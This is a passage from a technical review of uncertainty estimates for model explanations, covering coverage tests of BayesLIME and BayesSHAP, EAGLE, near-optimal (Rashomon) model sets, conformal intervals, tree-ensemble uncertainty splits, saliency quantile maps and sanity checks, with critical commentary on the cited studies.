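The German Credit coverage figures given earlier come from a wider test by Slack and colleagues, who checked intervals from 100 perturbations against runs with 10,000. They used random forests for the two tabular datasets and neural networks for the images.

| Data | BayesLIME coverage | BayesSHAP coverage |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
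| ImageNet photographs, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| MNIST handwritten digits, seven classes | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

BayesLIME's 95% intervals had coverage between 91.4% and 97.2%, which is close to the target. BayesSHAP's were less reliable, with coverage between 87.9% and 98.4%. Its lowest coverage was on COMPAS, where the intervals missed more than twice as often as the intended 5%. (The paper's text gives BayesSHAP's lowest coverage as 89.2%, but its table shows 87.9%.)

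These results are good evidence that BayesLIME's intervals capture sampling error. The longer run also has sampling error, but it uses 100 times as many queries, so its standard error is only about a tenth as large, too small to affect the comparison much.

The test cannot detect errors that the two runs share. Both use the same model, weights and method of generating perturbations, so if a straight line describes the model poorly near the case, it does so equally in both. The percentages also average over all features, so coverage could be lower for the few features with the largest attributions, which are the ones a lender would report to Alice.

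Good coverage also depends on a weak prior on τ². For the digit 4, BayesLIME's coverage was 95.7% with the weakest prior tested. It fell to 72.2% when the prior was equivalent to 100 earlier observations with almost no error, because the intervals became too narrow. Priors equivalent to many observations with large errors made the intervals too wide, which raised coverage to 100%.

### Choosing queries to narrow the interval

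The posterior can also guide the choice of queries. BayesLIME can predict the model's output for a perturbation that it has not yet tried, and the variance of this prediction is approximately

(zᵀVz + 1) · s²

Slack and colleagues' focused sampling starts with a small random set of queries. It then generates a pool of candidate perturbations, computes the variance of the regression's prediction for each, and draws a random batch weighted towards those with high variance. It queries the model on the batch, refits the regression and repeats. On photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling got within a set distance of the 10,000-query attributions after 300 queries, whereas random sampling took more than 450. Both methods converged on the same attributions, so choosing queries selectively caused no visible bias.

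With focused sampling, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP explanations were on average 53% more stable between similar cases than those of LIME and SHAP. The Bayesian formula alone cannot explain this gain, since φ̂ equals the ordinary estimate when the queries are the same. The gain may not extend to reruns on a single case. In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) measured the overlap in the top five features between runs on COMPAS, where 1 means complete agreement. BayesLIME with focused sampling scored 0.770 and plain LIME scored 0.772.

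Chugh and colleagues propose a different selection rule, in a method called EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations). It uses the same kind of regression as BayesLIME but picks the queries that should reduce the uncertainty about φ the most. The expected reduction from querying z, measured as entropy, is

½ log(1 + π(z) · zᵀVz)

so EAGLE picks the candidates with the largest π(z)·zᵀVz. The difference from focused sampling is the weight π(z). Suppose that zᵀVz is 0.4 for a distant perturbation with a weight of 0.1, and 0.2 for a nearby one with a weight of 0.8. Focused sampling favours the distant perturbation, although the regression will almost ignore it. EAGLE scores the two at 0.04 and 0.16 and picks the nearby one.

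Chugh and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, using 50 cases from each and 500 queries per case. EAGLE's top five features were more consistent across runs than BayesLIME's on all six datasets (0.775 against 0.631 on German Credit), but one other method did better than EAGLE on COMPAS and another did better on ImageNet. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to shrink the posterior as much as BayesLIME did with 500.

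Choosing queries takes time, however. On COMPAS, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds to produce an explanation with 500 queries and BayesLIME took 14.6 seconds, while LIME, which queries at random, took 0.11 seconds. In EAGLE's 8.2 seconds, LIME could make tens of thousands of queries. Careful selection is therefore worthwhile mainly when each query is slow or expensive.

EAGLE also produces 90% credible intervals. In two published examples, one from German Credit and one from a census-income dataset, its intervals were narrower than those of BayesLIME and another Bayesian version of LIME. But Chugh and colleagues don't test whether the intervals contain the long-run attributions.

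This omission matters because EAGLE uses a stronger prior on the attributions than BayesLIME does. The prior precision, which sets how strongly the attributions are pulled towards zero, equals the number of features in EAGLE and 1 in BayesLIME. A stronger prior narrows the posterior without any new data, and in Chugh and colleagues' own tests their main measure of efficiency rose steadily as they strengthened the prior.

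An invented example with a single feature shows how this could harm coverage. Suppose the queries supply a precision of 80 and the prior a precision of 20, which pulls the estimate a fifth of the way to zero. If the long-run attribution is 0.5, the estimate will be about 0.4. With s = 0.2, the 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.44 and misses 0.5. More queries would eventually overcome the prior, but a user who stopped because the interval looked narrow would be misled. A test like Slack and colleagues' could show whether this happens at EAGLE's actual settings.

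*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a coverage test of intervals in this family, with poor results. The attributions measured the effect of each word on Laya, a model that makes decisions about short utterances. The true effects were known because Laya's exact probabilities were available. The intervals, however, were computed from probabilities rounded in the same way as those of Jev, another system, which gives its users only rounded figures.

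The 90% credible intervals for the effect of a word given all the others contained the true value 58.8% of the time in Portuguese and 55.4% in English. Coverage was 63.8% in Portuguese and 71.8% in English for a measure that, like the Shapley value, splits each interaction equally between the two words involved. Two published Shapley estimators with uncertainty estimates did no better on the same data.

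Rounding seems to be a large part of the problem. Even when the true effects followed the regression model exactly, coverage was only 81%, and it fell to between 72% and 74% when the rounded probability for the full utterance was 1.00. A rounded value of 1.00 can mean any probability from 0.995 up, and repeating the query returns the same value, so the error does not average out. Users who can get unrounded probabilities and whose inputs have at most eight words do not need an interval for sampling error, because they can get the exact effects by querying every subset of the words, at most 256 in total.

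## Uncertainty about which model to explain

A lender that queries its model often enough can reduce the sampling error in a borrower's attributions almost to zero. But if the lender retrained the model on the same data, the new model might be just as accurate and give different attributions for the same borrower. This variation between models matters for learning about borrowers in general, but not for auditing the deployed model.

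When features are highly correlated, almost equally accurate models can have different attributions, as with the two identical features earlier. Suppose income and savings, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.99. The outcome is income plus noise with a variance of 1. Model A predicts from income alone and model B from savings alone. A's expected squared error is 1.00 and B's is 1.02, a difference too small to detect reliably with 100 test cases. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on both features, marginal SHAP gives income an attribution of 1 in model A and 0 in model B.

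Training a neural network involves random choices that can lead to different models. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied three of these choices separately: the initial weights, the order of the training cases, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 100 networks per setting and measured how many top-ranked features two networks shared when both predicted the same class. On three tabular datasets, networks with different initial weights generally shared the fewest, although accuracy varied little. For handwritten digits, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points. The effects of the three sources of randomness differed less on images, but the image networks also had a different architecture, so the reason is unclear.

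Fixing the random seed makes a training run repeatable, but it gives no reason to prefer that run's explanation to another's.

Retraining matters most when data are scarce. Hwang and colleagues found that on German Credit and a diabetes dataset of 392 cases, retraining generally changed SHAP attributions more than rerunning the explainer did. On two datasets of about 45,000 cases each, rerunning the explainer changed them more.

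Retraining only one kind of model also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing that kind. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that feature attributions differ systematically between accurate models of different kinds, such as linear and tree-based ones. A loan applicant whom both kinds of model reject could then get different advice about what to change, depending on which kind the lender chose.

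The simplest way to build an interval is to retrain the model many times and take the middle 95% of the attributions, but this interval may miss the explanation of f*, the best model in the class. Marx and colleagues propose three ways to build an interval that contains this explanation at a stated rate.

### Extreme explanations among near-optimal models

The first construction needs no prior. It starts from a bound ε on the gap between a model's average loss on the training data, L̂, and its expected loss on new data, L. For sufficiently simple model classes, learning theory supplies an ε that holds for every model in the class at once with a probability of at least 95%. If f̂ is the model with the lowest training loss, then

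L̂(f*) ≤ L(f*) + ε ≤ L(f̂) + ε ≤ L̂(f̂) + 2ε

The first and last steps use the bound, and the middle step holds because f* has the lowest expected loss. So the training loss of f* is within 2ε of the minimum training loss. If the minimum is 0.30 and ε is 0.02, f* is one of the models with a training loss of 0.34 or less. The interval runs from the lowest attribution among those models to the highest.

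To find the lowest, Marx and colleagues train models to minimise

λ · φ(f) + (1 − λ) · L̂(f)

where φ(f) is the attribution and λ ranges from 0 to 1. A larger λ puts more pressure on the attribution and less on accuracy. They keep the smallest attribution from a model within the loss limit, then repeat the search with the sign of φ reversed to find the highest.

The resulting interval contains the explanation of f* with at least 95% probability, whatever the true model is. However, this guarantee holds only if the search finds the exact extremes. If it misses the most extreme model, the interval is too narrow, and for neural networks it is usually impossible to confirm that the search succeeded.

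### Quantiles over posterior samples

The second construction is a Bayesian credible interval. The analyst chooses a prior over models, draws models from the posterior and explains each one. With 199 draws, the 95% interval runs from the 5th smallest attribution to the 195th. The attribution from one more draw would be equally likely to fall into any of the 200 gaps around the sorted values, and 190 of those gaps lie inside the interval.

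This guarantee means that, given the particular dataset observed, the true model's explanation lies in the interval with a probability of at least 95%. It assumes that the prior and the noise model are right and that the draws come from the exact posterior. Exact draws are easy for linear regression with Gaussian noise but require too much computation for neural networks, and the guarantee does not hold for approximate draws.

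### Conformal calibration on simulated models

Conformal prediction needs calibration cases with known answers, but nobody observes the true explanation of a real dataset. The third construction therefore simulates such cases:

1. Draw a model from the prior and compute its explanation.
2. Use that model to generate new outcomes for the real inputs.
3. Fit a model to the simulated data in the usual way and explain it.
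4. Record the distance between the two explanations.
5. Repeat this 100 times and take the 96th smallest distance.
6. Fit a model to the real data, explain it, and report its explanation plus or minus that distance.

If the true model is a draw from the prior, its distance is exchangeable with the simulated distances, so coverage is at least 95%. The analyst only needs to sample from the prior, which is easy even for neural networks.

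The trade-off is a weaker guarantee, because coverage is averaged over all the models and datasets that the prior could produce and could be lower for datasets like the lender's. The real outcomes affect the interval's centre but not its width, since every recorded distance comes from simulated outcomes.

### The coverage test

Marx and colleagues tested the constructions on simulated data, where they knew the true model. Two of the three features had a correlation of 0.99, and the third was independent. They drew 100 sets of true coefficients from a standard normal distribution and generated 100 data points from each, with a noise variance of 1. They compared the constructions with a naive method that fits 100 models to subsamples of the data and reports the spread of their explanations. All the intervals were meant to have 95% coverage.

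| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive resampling | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Extremes of the near-optimal set | 100% | 3.93 |
| Posterior quantiles | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal calibration | 96.0% | 1.05 |

The worst-case method's intervals always contained the true value, but they were about four times as wide as those of the two methods that use a prior. Each coverage figure comes from 100 models with three features each, so the difference between 95.0% and 96.0% is well within sampling noise.

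In this test, the two prior-based methods had the correct prior. Marx and colleagues then drew the true coefficients from distributions that the methods did not expect:

| True coefficients | Bayesian coverage | Conformal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| As the prior assumes | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| Mean of 1 instead of 0 | 75.1% | 98.7% |
| Half the assumed variance | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The fall in coverage to 75.1% is larger than the described set-up can explain. A prior mean of 1 raises the first two coefficients together, but 100 data points determine their sum closely. By the standard formula for linear regression, the wrong prior mean shifts the estimates of those two coefficients by about 0.005 each, while their posterior standard deviation is about 0.5. The estimate of the third shifts by 0.01, and its posterior standard deviation is 0.1. Coverage should have stayed near 95%, so the drop probably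 has another cause, such as a difference between the code and the paper's description.

A prior causes larger errors when it is wrong about something the data don't determine well, which here is the difference between the first two coefficients. If their true values were 3 and −1, the Bayesian estimates would average about 2 and 0, and the 95% interval for the first coefficient would miss its true value about half the time.

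The conformal method has higher coverage under both wrong priors, but this does not make it safe in general. If fitted explanations are closer to the truth in the simulations than in reality, the recorded distances will be too short and coverage will fall.

The simulation was also favourable because both the true relationship and the fitted models were linear. Marx and colleagues also applied the conformal method to eight real regression datasets, but coverage can't be measured on these because the true explanations are unknown. In data on the fuel economy of cars, engine displacement, horsepower and weight had high importance and narrow intervals. In a protein dataset, the intervals didn't support any meaningful conclusions about which features mattered more. The prior for these experiments was a neural network with random Gaussian weights, so the intervals can be trusted only as far as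 real relationships resemble the ones such networks produce.

### Why naive resampling fails

The naive method misses any error that the fitted models share. Marx and colleagues fitted their models by ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients. If the true coefficients of the two correlated features are 1 and 0, giving each feature a coefficient of ½ predicts almost as well and halves the penalty, from 1 to ½. With 100 data points and a penalty of strength 1, the ridge estimates average about 0.75 and 0.25.

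Every subsample has the same two correlated features, so every fit is biased towards an even split between them. The explanations cluster around the wrong answer, and fitting more models only locates that cluster more precisely. Overlap between the subsamples probably narrowed the intervals further.

When the penalty matches the prior, the Bayesian estimate has exactly the same bias as the penalized estimate. Its interval is still wide enough, because the posterior includes the uncertainty about how the weight divides between the two features.

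Resampling can work with an unbiased fitting method such as ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, but a 95% interval for the first coefficient would then be about 2.8 wide. Most modern models are regularised in some way, as ridge regression is, and the effect on their explanations is usually unknown.

### Near-optimal sets

Other researchers report how explanations vary across all good models instead of searching for a single best one. A near-optimal set contains every model in a class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the loss of the best model or a reference model. Many papers call this a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

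Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure a model's reliance on a feature as its expected loss when the feature's values are scrambled, divided by its ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. Their model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the near-optimal set. If the top of the range is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little increase in loss. If the bottom is high, every good model depends on it.

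This range differs from a confidence interval in that it comes with no probability unless someone also accounts for the limited data. Fisher and colleagues derive bounds that do so, and they describe the resulting intervals as impractically wide. One step enlarges the tolerance by

2B · √(ln(3/δ) / 2n)

where B is the largest possible difference in loss between two models on one case, n is the number of cases and δ is the permitted chance of error. For a classifier scored by its error rate, with 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this adds nine percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 82,000 cases. In their data analysis, they use a bootstrap instead.

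Marx and colleagues' first construction is also a range over a set of near-optimal models. It uses a tolerance of 2ε so that the set contains f* with high probability. If an analyst picks a tolerance for convenience, such as one percentage point of accuracy, the set may not contain f* with high probability.

A set of near-optimal models can also help audit a model that the auditor cannot inspect. COMPAS is both a dataset and a proprietary score used in US courts. Fisher and colleagues looked for models that predict the score from criminal records, age, race and sex, and computed how much any accurate model could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company could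 check.

Separate ranges for each feature don't show how features trade off against each other. In the income and savings example, one good model ignores income and another ignores savings, so both ranges include zero, but no good model ignores both. In *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), Dong and Rudin therefore record each good model's reliance on all the features as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. In the example, the cloud of points would show that reliance on savings rises as reliance on income falls.

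### Keeping only what all good models agree on

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) explains a single prediction using only the statements that are true of every model in the near-optimal set. It ranks one feature above another if all the models give the first a larger attribution, and leaves the pair unranked if the models disagree.

In an example from Laberge and colleagues, the first two of four features matter equally to the true outcome at the point being explained. They trained five neural networks with errors between 0.47 and 0.62, small compared with the outcome's standard deviation of 4.91. Four of the five ranked the second feature above the first, and averaging the attributions gave 4.65 for the second and 3.90 for the first. The fifth network reversed the order and had the second-lowest error. Laberge and colleagues' rule correctly leaves the two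 features unranked, but still places both above the third and the third above the fourth.

The rule is cautious because it drops a statement if even one model contradicts it. A larger tolerance admits more models, so fewer statements remain. The guarantee requires checking the whole near-optimal set. Laberge and colleagues can do this for additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but five retrained networks are only a small sample of their near-optimal set. Models that share a bias, like the ridge fits above, could all produce the same false ranking.

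The number of near-optimal models is a poor guide to how much they differ. On tabular data, Apicella and colleagues found fewer near-optimal networks when they varied the initial weights than when they varied the order of the data, but the predictions and attributions of those networks differed more.

### Near-optimal sets from resampled data

The near-optimal set depends on which cases are in the dataset. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, resampled a simulated dataset of 124 cases 500 times and computed the set each time. Its size ranged from ten models to over ten thousand. On one resample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the set, so some near-optimal models did not rely on it. On another, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every model in the set relied on it.

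Donnelly and colleagues combine the resamples into one distribution of the feature's importance. For each resampled dataset, they find the set of near-optimal models and compute the share of those models in which the feature's importance is at most k. They then average these shares over the resamples, for every value of k. Suppose one resample gives a set of ten models with a share of 40%, and another gives a set of 10,000 models with a share of 90%. The average is 65%, whereas pooling all the models would give almost 90%, because nearly all of them come from the larger set.

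They prove that their estimate converges as the number of resamples grows. To connect it to the true process, they must also assume that if the good models have nearly the same loss as the true process, they also have nearly the same importances. They argue that this is realistic for linear and additive models. But when features are nearly identical, models A and B have almost the same loss and opposite importances, so the assumption helps little in the case that causes the most trouble. The distribution also gives the share of good models with some property, which is not the probability that the true process has it.

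### Splitting the uncertainty of tree ensembles

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different resample of the data. *UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) uses the differences between the trees to split the uncertainty of SHAP values into three components: aleatoric (from noise in the data), epistemic (from lack of knowledge) and entanglement (from the interaction of the two). If the split were right, a hospital could use it to judge whether collecting more data could make an explanation more certain.

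The method trains one forest and scores each tree on the cases left out of its training sample. It draws random weights for the trees, favouring accurate ones, and uses them to pick a smaller forest. It repeats this 20 to 50 times. The average variance of SHAP values between trees within a small forest is reported as aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the average SHAP value between small forests as epistemic uncertainty.

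For patients with short hospital stays, the SHAP value for the number of transfers within the hospital had an epistemic standard deviation of 0.133, and its sign was consistent in 79.8% of the results. Dubey and colleagues advise retraining a model when this standard deviation reaches 0.1.

They tested the method on three health datasets and did not check any component against a known truth. There are also reasons to doubt that the components measure what their names suggest:

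- The formula behind the split is wrong in general. It sets the total variance equal to the aleatoric term plus the epistemic term minus a covariance. Suppose that a coin flip during training, independent of the data, decides between two forests in which a feature's SHAP value is 0 or 1. The total variance is 0.25. The formula gives 0.25 for each of the first two terms and zero for the covariance, and so a total of 0.5.
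- The algorithm computes a different entanglement term from the one in the formula, namely the covariance between the small forests' means and their variances. This is in cubed units, so nobody can subtract it from a variance.
- The user partly sets the epistemic component. If v is the weighted variance of SHAP values between trees, the random weights alone give the forest's average a variance of v/(α + 1), where α is a setting. Raising α from 0.5 to 9 cuts this from two thirds of v to a tenth, with no new data. Dubey and colleagues used a different α for each dataset.
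- The aleatoric component includes differences that come from how the forest resamples cases and features. Those are not irreducible noise in the data.

Dubey and colleagues also report that important features had the most uncertain SHAP values, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.89 between importance and standard deviation in the hospital data. We should expect some correlation, because SHAP values that are all close to zero can't vary much. Dividing each standard deviation by the feature's importance would give a fairer comparison.

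Researchers could test UbiQTree directly by simulating many datasets from a known process, training a forest on each, and comparing the actual variance of the SHAP values across forests with the variance that UbiQTree reports from a single forest. They could then add training data and check whether the epistemic component shrinks while the aleatoric one stays the same.

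## Saliency maps with uncertainty for each pixel

Retraining a network changes its saliency maps, which can each contain thousands of attributions. To estimate the uncertainty of each attribution, researchers draw a set of plausible networks, make a map from each, and summarise the maps pixel by pixel.

Several methods can produce the networks. An ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network and leaves dropout on after training, so each pass omits a different random set of units. The Laplace approximation draws new weights from a normal distribution centred on the trained ones. Networks produced by dropout or the Laplace approximation are approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior, and many researchers treat ensemble members the same way.

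Suppose that five networks give one pixel attributions of 0.45, 0.50, 0.30, −0.10 and 0.35.

| Summary | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | Sum of 1.50, divided by 5 |
| Variance | 0.056 | Squared distances from the mean, summed and divided by 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | Square root of the variance |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.79 | Standard deviation divided by the mean |
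| 5% quantile | −0.10 | Lowest of the five |
| 95% quantile | 0.50 | Highest of the five |
| Agreement | 80% | Share of networks with a positive attribution |

Repeating this for every pixel gives one map per summary. The coefficient of variation is unstable for pixels with a mean near zero, because dividing by that mean makes it very large. The quantiles are imprecise with so few draws. Only four of the six gaps around the five sorted values lie between the 5% and 95% quantiles, so the band between them would contain a sixth network's attribution only two thirds of the time.

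Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, made saliency maps with uncertainty for each pixel, using small photographs and pictures of facial expressions. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as it passes them back through the network, gave maps with less spread than integrated gradients. They conclude that its explanations are "highly confident". But a method that mostly traced the edges in an image would also give similar maps across networks, whatever the networks had learned.

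They also deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the score for the correct class fell. Ranking the pixels by standard deviation worked about as well as ranking them by mean. With ensembles and Guided Backpropagation, the two deletion scores differed by at most 0.04 in each of the ten classes of photographs. The standard deviation is probably large mainly where the attribution is large, so a map of standard deviations may add little to the map of means.

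### Low and high quantiles

In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) used quantiles to make a map more or less cautious. If a pixel's 5% quantile is positive, its attribution is positive in about 95% of the drawn networks. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides each unit's share among its inputs according to their contributions. For a photograph that a network classified as a castle, the ordinary map gave positive attributions to the castle and to a gas lamppost. In the 5% map, the castle stayed positive but the lamppost turned negative, because the sign of the lamppost's attribution varied among the drawn networks.

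In a second paper, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, call the 5% map the Intersection and the 95% map the Union. Roughly, the Intersection shows what is relevant in nearly all the networks and the Union what is relevant in at least some. They tested both on 10,000 images of handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, where only the digit should matter. These are the results for an ensemble of 100 networks:

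| Map | Share of positive attribution on the digit | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection (5%) | 99.99% | 0.156 |
| Average | 93.6% | 0.497 |
| Union (95%) | 77.4% | 0.877 |

The ranking score is the chance that a random digit pixel has a higher attribution than a random background pixel, so guessing gives 0.5. The pixels that the Intersection marks as positive are almost always part of the digit. The Union covers more of the digit but also marks more of the background.

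The Intersection's ranking score is far below chance, so its values are usually lower on the digit than off it. This is probably because the networks' attributions vary more on the digit. Wide variation lowers the 5% quantile and raises the 95% quantile even where the average is zero. A pixel may therefore be bright in the Union even though most of the networks give it near-zero or negative attributions for the class.

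The Intersection was also less reliable with the Laplace approximation. On average, 78% of its positive attribution fell on the digit, compared with 85% for the Average map. The Intersection's share had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across images, which is consistent with about a fifth of the images scoring zero and the rest scoring close to 100%.

On slides of lung tissue, the ranking score for cancer cells rose from 0.596 at the 1% quantile to 0.720 at the 99% quantile, compared with 0.664 for the average map. Bykov and colleagues suggest high quantiles for screening, where missing a tumour is dangerous, and low quantiles for finding the tissue most likely to be cancerous. They also examined a classifier known to recognise horses partly by a watermark on the photographs. The watermark's attribution was still positive in the 5% map, so the fault was systematic. Agreement among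 networks is therefore useful to an auditor, but networks can agree on a feature they shouldn't rely on.

Computing quantiles separately for each pixel also hides trade-offs between pixels. If half of the networks use one of two interchangeable pixels and half use the other, the Intersection is blank at both. Bykov and colleagues group similar maps and average the maps in each group to recover such patterns. This gave seven groups for one picture of a pair of trousers.

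For gradients and integrated gradients, the average of the networks' saliency maps equals the saliency map of their average output, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. This does not hold in general for LIME.

### A general framework tested on voltage signals

*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the explanation distribution as the distribution of maps produced by applying any explainer to randomly drawn networks. The framework covers all the summaries above and also includes agreement sets, which contain the positions whose attribution exceeds a threshold in at least a chosen share of the networks.

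They bound the error of the average map. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its error at every position is at most

W + C · √(ln(2N/δ) / 2S)

where N is the number of positions, S the number of independently drawn networks and C the range of possible attributions. W is the Wasserstein distance between the maps from the exact posterior and those from the approximation in use. It measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other.

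The second term shrinks slowly with more draws. For a signal with 640 positions, attributions between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, it is 1.01 with five networks, which is larger than the whole range of attributions. With 20 networks it is 0.50, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 2,030 networks. W does not shrink with more draws, and computing it requires a good reference for the exact posterior.

Chen and colleagues tested the framework on simulated voltage signals from a power grid, with 15 types of disturbance, such as sags, swells and spikes. Because they generated the signals, they knew where each disturbance was. Their main explainer, occlusion, masks a short stretch of the signal and records how much the probability of the class changes.

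They scored each map in two ways. Overlap takes as many top-ranked positions as the disturbance has and divides the number of positions in both sets by the number in either. Relevance mass is the share of the total attribution that lies inside the disturbance. For eight disturbance types, almost every method had an overlap of about 0.997, since the disturbance filled nearly the whole signal. The other seven types are more informative:

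| Map, using occlusion | Overlap | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.257 | 0.173 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| Ensemble of five, 5% quantile | 0.273 | 0.193 |
| Ensemble of five, variance | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Laplace, mean | 0.257 | 0.165 |
| Dropout, mean | 0.252 | 0.184 |

Averaging over the ensemble raised the overlap by 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.049), but it lowered the relevance mass, and the overlap improved for only five of the seven types. The interval reflects variation between five test sets and apparently leaves out the variation from training another ensemble, which is the kind of uncertainty the framework is about.

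Small changes to the input also changed the maps. For the same seven types, adding noise at a hundredth of the signal's power reduced the correlation between the old and new average maps to 0.11. Changing the amplitude by 5% gave a correlation between 0.66 and 0.70.

### Why a variance map is not a calibrated interval

These localisation scores test whether a map highlights the right place, but not whether its uncertainty bands have the right width. Chen and colleagues also measured how often a band contained the attribution from another network drawn in the same way. The range of four ensemble members contained the fifth member's attribution 60.1% of the time, almost exactly the expected 60%. Bands labelled 90% and built from 20 dropout draws contained 82.1% of new draws, which is also what this construction should give. They point out that neither result compares the bands with the true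 posterior.

That posterior cannot be computed exactly for most neural networks, and the approximations can be poor. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) found in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* that common methods, including the Laplace approximation, did not update consistently on new data and lost information from old data.

The user's settings can also determine the spread. Suppose a linear model has dropout on its inputs, and the surviving inputs are scaled up to keep the average output the same. A pixel with an attribution of 0.4 then has a standard deviation of 0.2 at a dropout rate of 20% and 0.4 at a rate of 50%. For given weights, these figures do not depend on how many images the model was trained on. For their Laplace approximation, Chen and colleagues multiplied the estimated curvature of the loss by 17.5 billion because the unscaled version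 varied the weights too much. They chose this factor to make the networks' confidence in their predictions realistic, which does not guarantee a realistic spread of maps.

Checking the coverage directly requires the true attribution of each pixel, which is rarely known. A digit's outline shows where the digit is, but not how much each pixel in it should count. The horse classifier used the watermark, so an accurate map of that network has to mark pixels outside the horse. Simulation can provide known answers, as in the conformal method of Marx and colleagues, but only for relationships like the simulated ones.

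Even calibrated intervals would be hard to read as a map. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels in total. If their 95% intervals had exactly 95% coverage, about 2,500 would miss their targets on average, and readers could not tell from the map which ones.

Maps of spread also differ from uncertainty attributions, which show where the uncertainty in a prediction comes from. A blurred part of a photograph could be bright on an uncertainty attribution map even if every network gave it the same attribution. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (Kose, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) presents both a saliency map averaged over sampled networks and a map of how each pixel affects the uncertainty of the prediction. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) divides the second kind of map into one for missing evidence and one for conflicting evidence.

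### Sanity checks

Without true attributions, researchers can at least check whether the spread responds sensibly when they damage the network. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, propose two tests:

- **Random weights:** replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the input side. The spread of the attributions should rise as more layers become random.
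- **Shuffled labels:** train a network on randomly reassigned labels. Its attributions should have more spread than those of a network trained on the real labels.

They ran both on a model of California house prices. Besides ensembles and dropout, they tried DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of units, and Flipout, which learns a normal distribution for each weight.

| Networks from | Guided Backpropagation, random weights | Guided Backpropagation, shuffled labels | LIME, random weights | LIME, shuffled labels |
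|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Dropout | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Flipout | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| DropConnect | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the ensemble passed all four tests. In the paper's results, dropout failed two of them on house prices, although the conclusion states that dropout always passes.

Dropout passed every test on photographs, but Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye used a weaker criterion there. They used an image similarity index to measure whether the maps changed, not whether the spread rose. With integrated gradients, the map of standard deviations became almost blank as they randomized more weights. This suggests that the spread fell, which should count as a failure under the original criterion.

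Passing these tests is also weak evidence that the error bars are good. The tests check only the direction of the change, so doubling or halving every standard deviation would not alter the results. Ensembles may also have an advantage in these tests. If each member gets its own random weights, the members lose what they had learned in common, so their maps would very likely diverge.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raises a related problem with tests of single maps that randomise the network from the output side. It shows that an explainer can score well by adding random noise to its maps. It also shows that some of the network's activity survives the randomisation, so a faithful map should keep some of its original structure.

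### Testing a region that the map itself chose

A doctor looking at a saliency map of a brain scan probably cares more about the highlighted region than about single pixels. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) tests whether the average brightness of that region differs from that of the same region in a healthy person's scan.

An ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. It assumes that the analyst chose the region without looking at the scan. Here the network selects the region using the scan itself, so the region may look unusual only because of noise.

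Suppose a network highlights a patch whenever it is more than 2 standard deviations brighter than the reference. In scans without tumours, noise alone pushes about 2.3% of patches over this threshold. Each of them has an ordinary one-sided p-value below 0.023, so every highlighted patch is a false positive in a test at the 5% level.

Selective inference corrects this by comparing the patch only with noise that would also have led the network to highlight it. For a patch that is 2.3 standard deviations brighter, the ordinary p-value is 0.011. But among noise patches more than 2 standard deviations brighter, a share of about 0.47 (0.011/0.023) also exceed 2.3, so the patch is not significant. It would have to be about 3.05 standard deviations brighter to be significant at the 5% level.

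A real network's choice depends on the whole scan in a complicated way, so the calculation takes more steps:

1. Record the highlighted region M and the observed difference t in average brightness.
2. Hold everything else about the two scans fixed, and let only this difference, z, vary.
3. Find every value of z for which the map would highlight exactly the same region.
4. Report the probability that z is at least as far from zero as t, given that z is one of those values.

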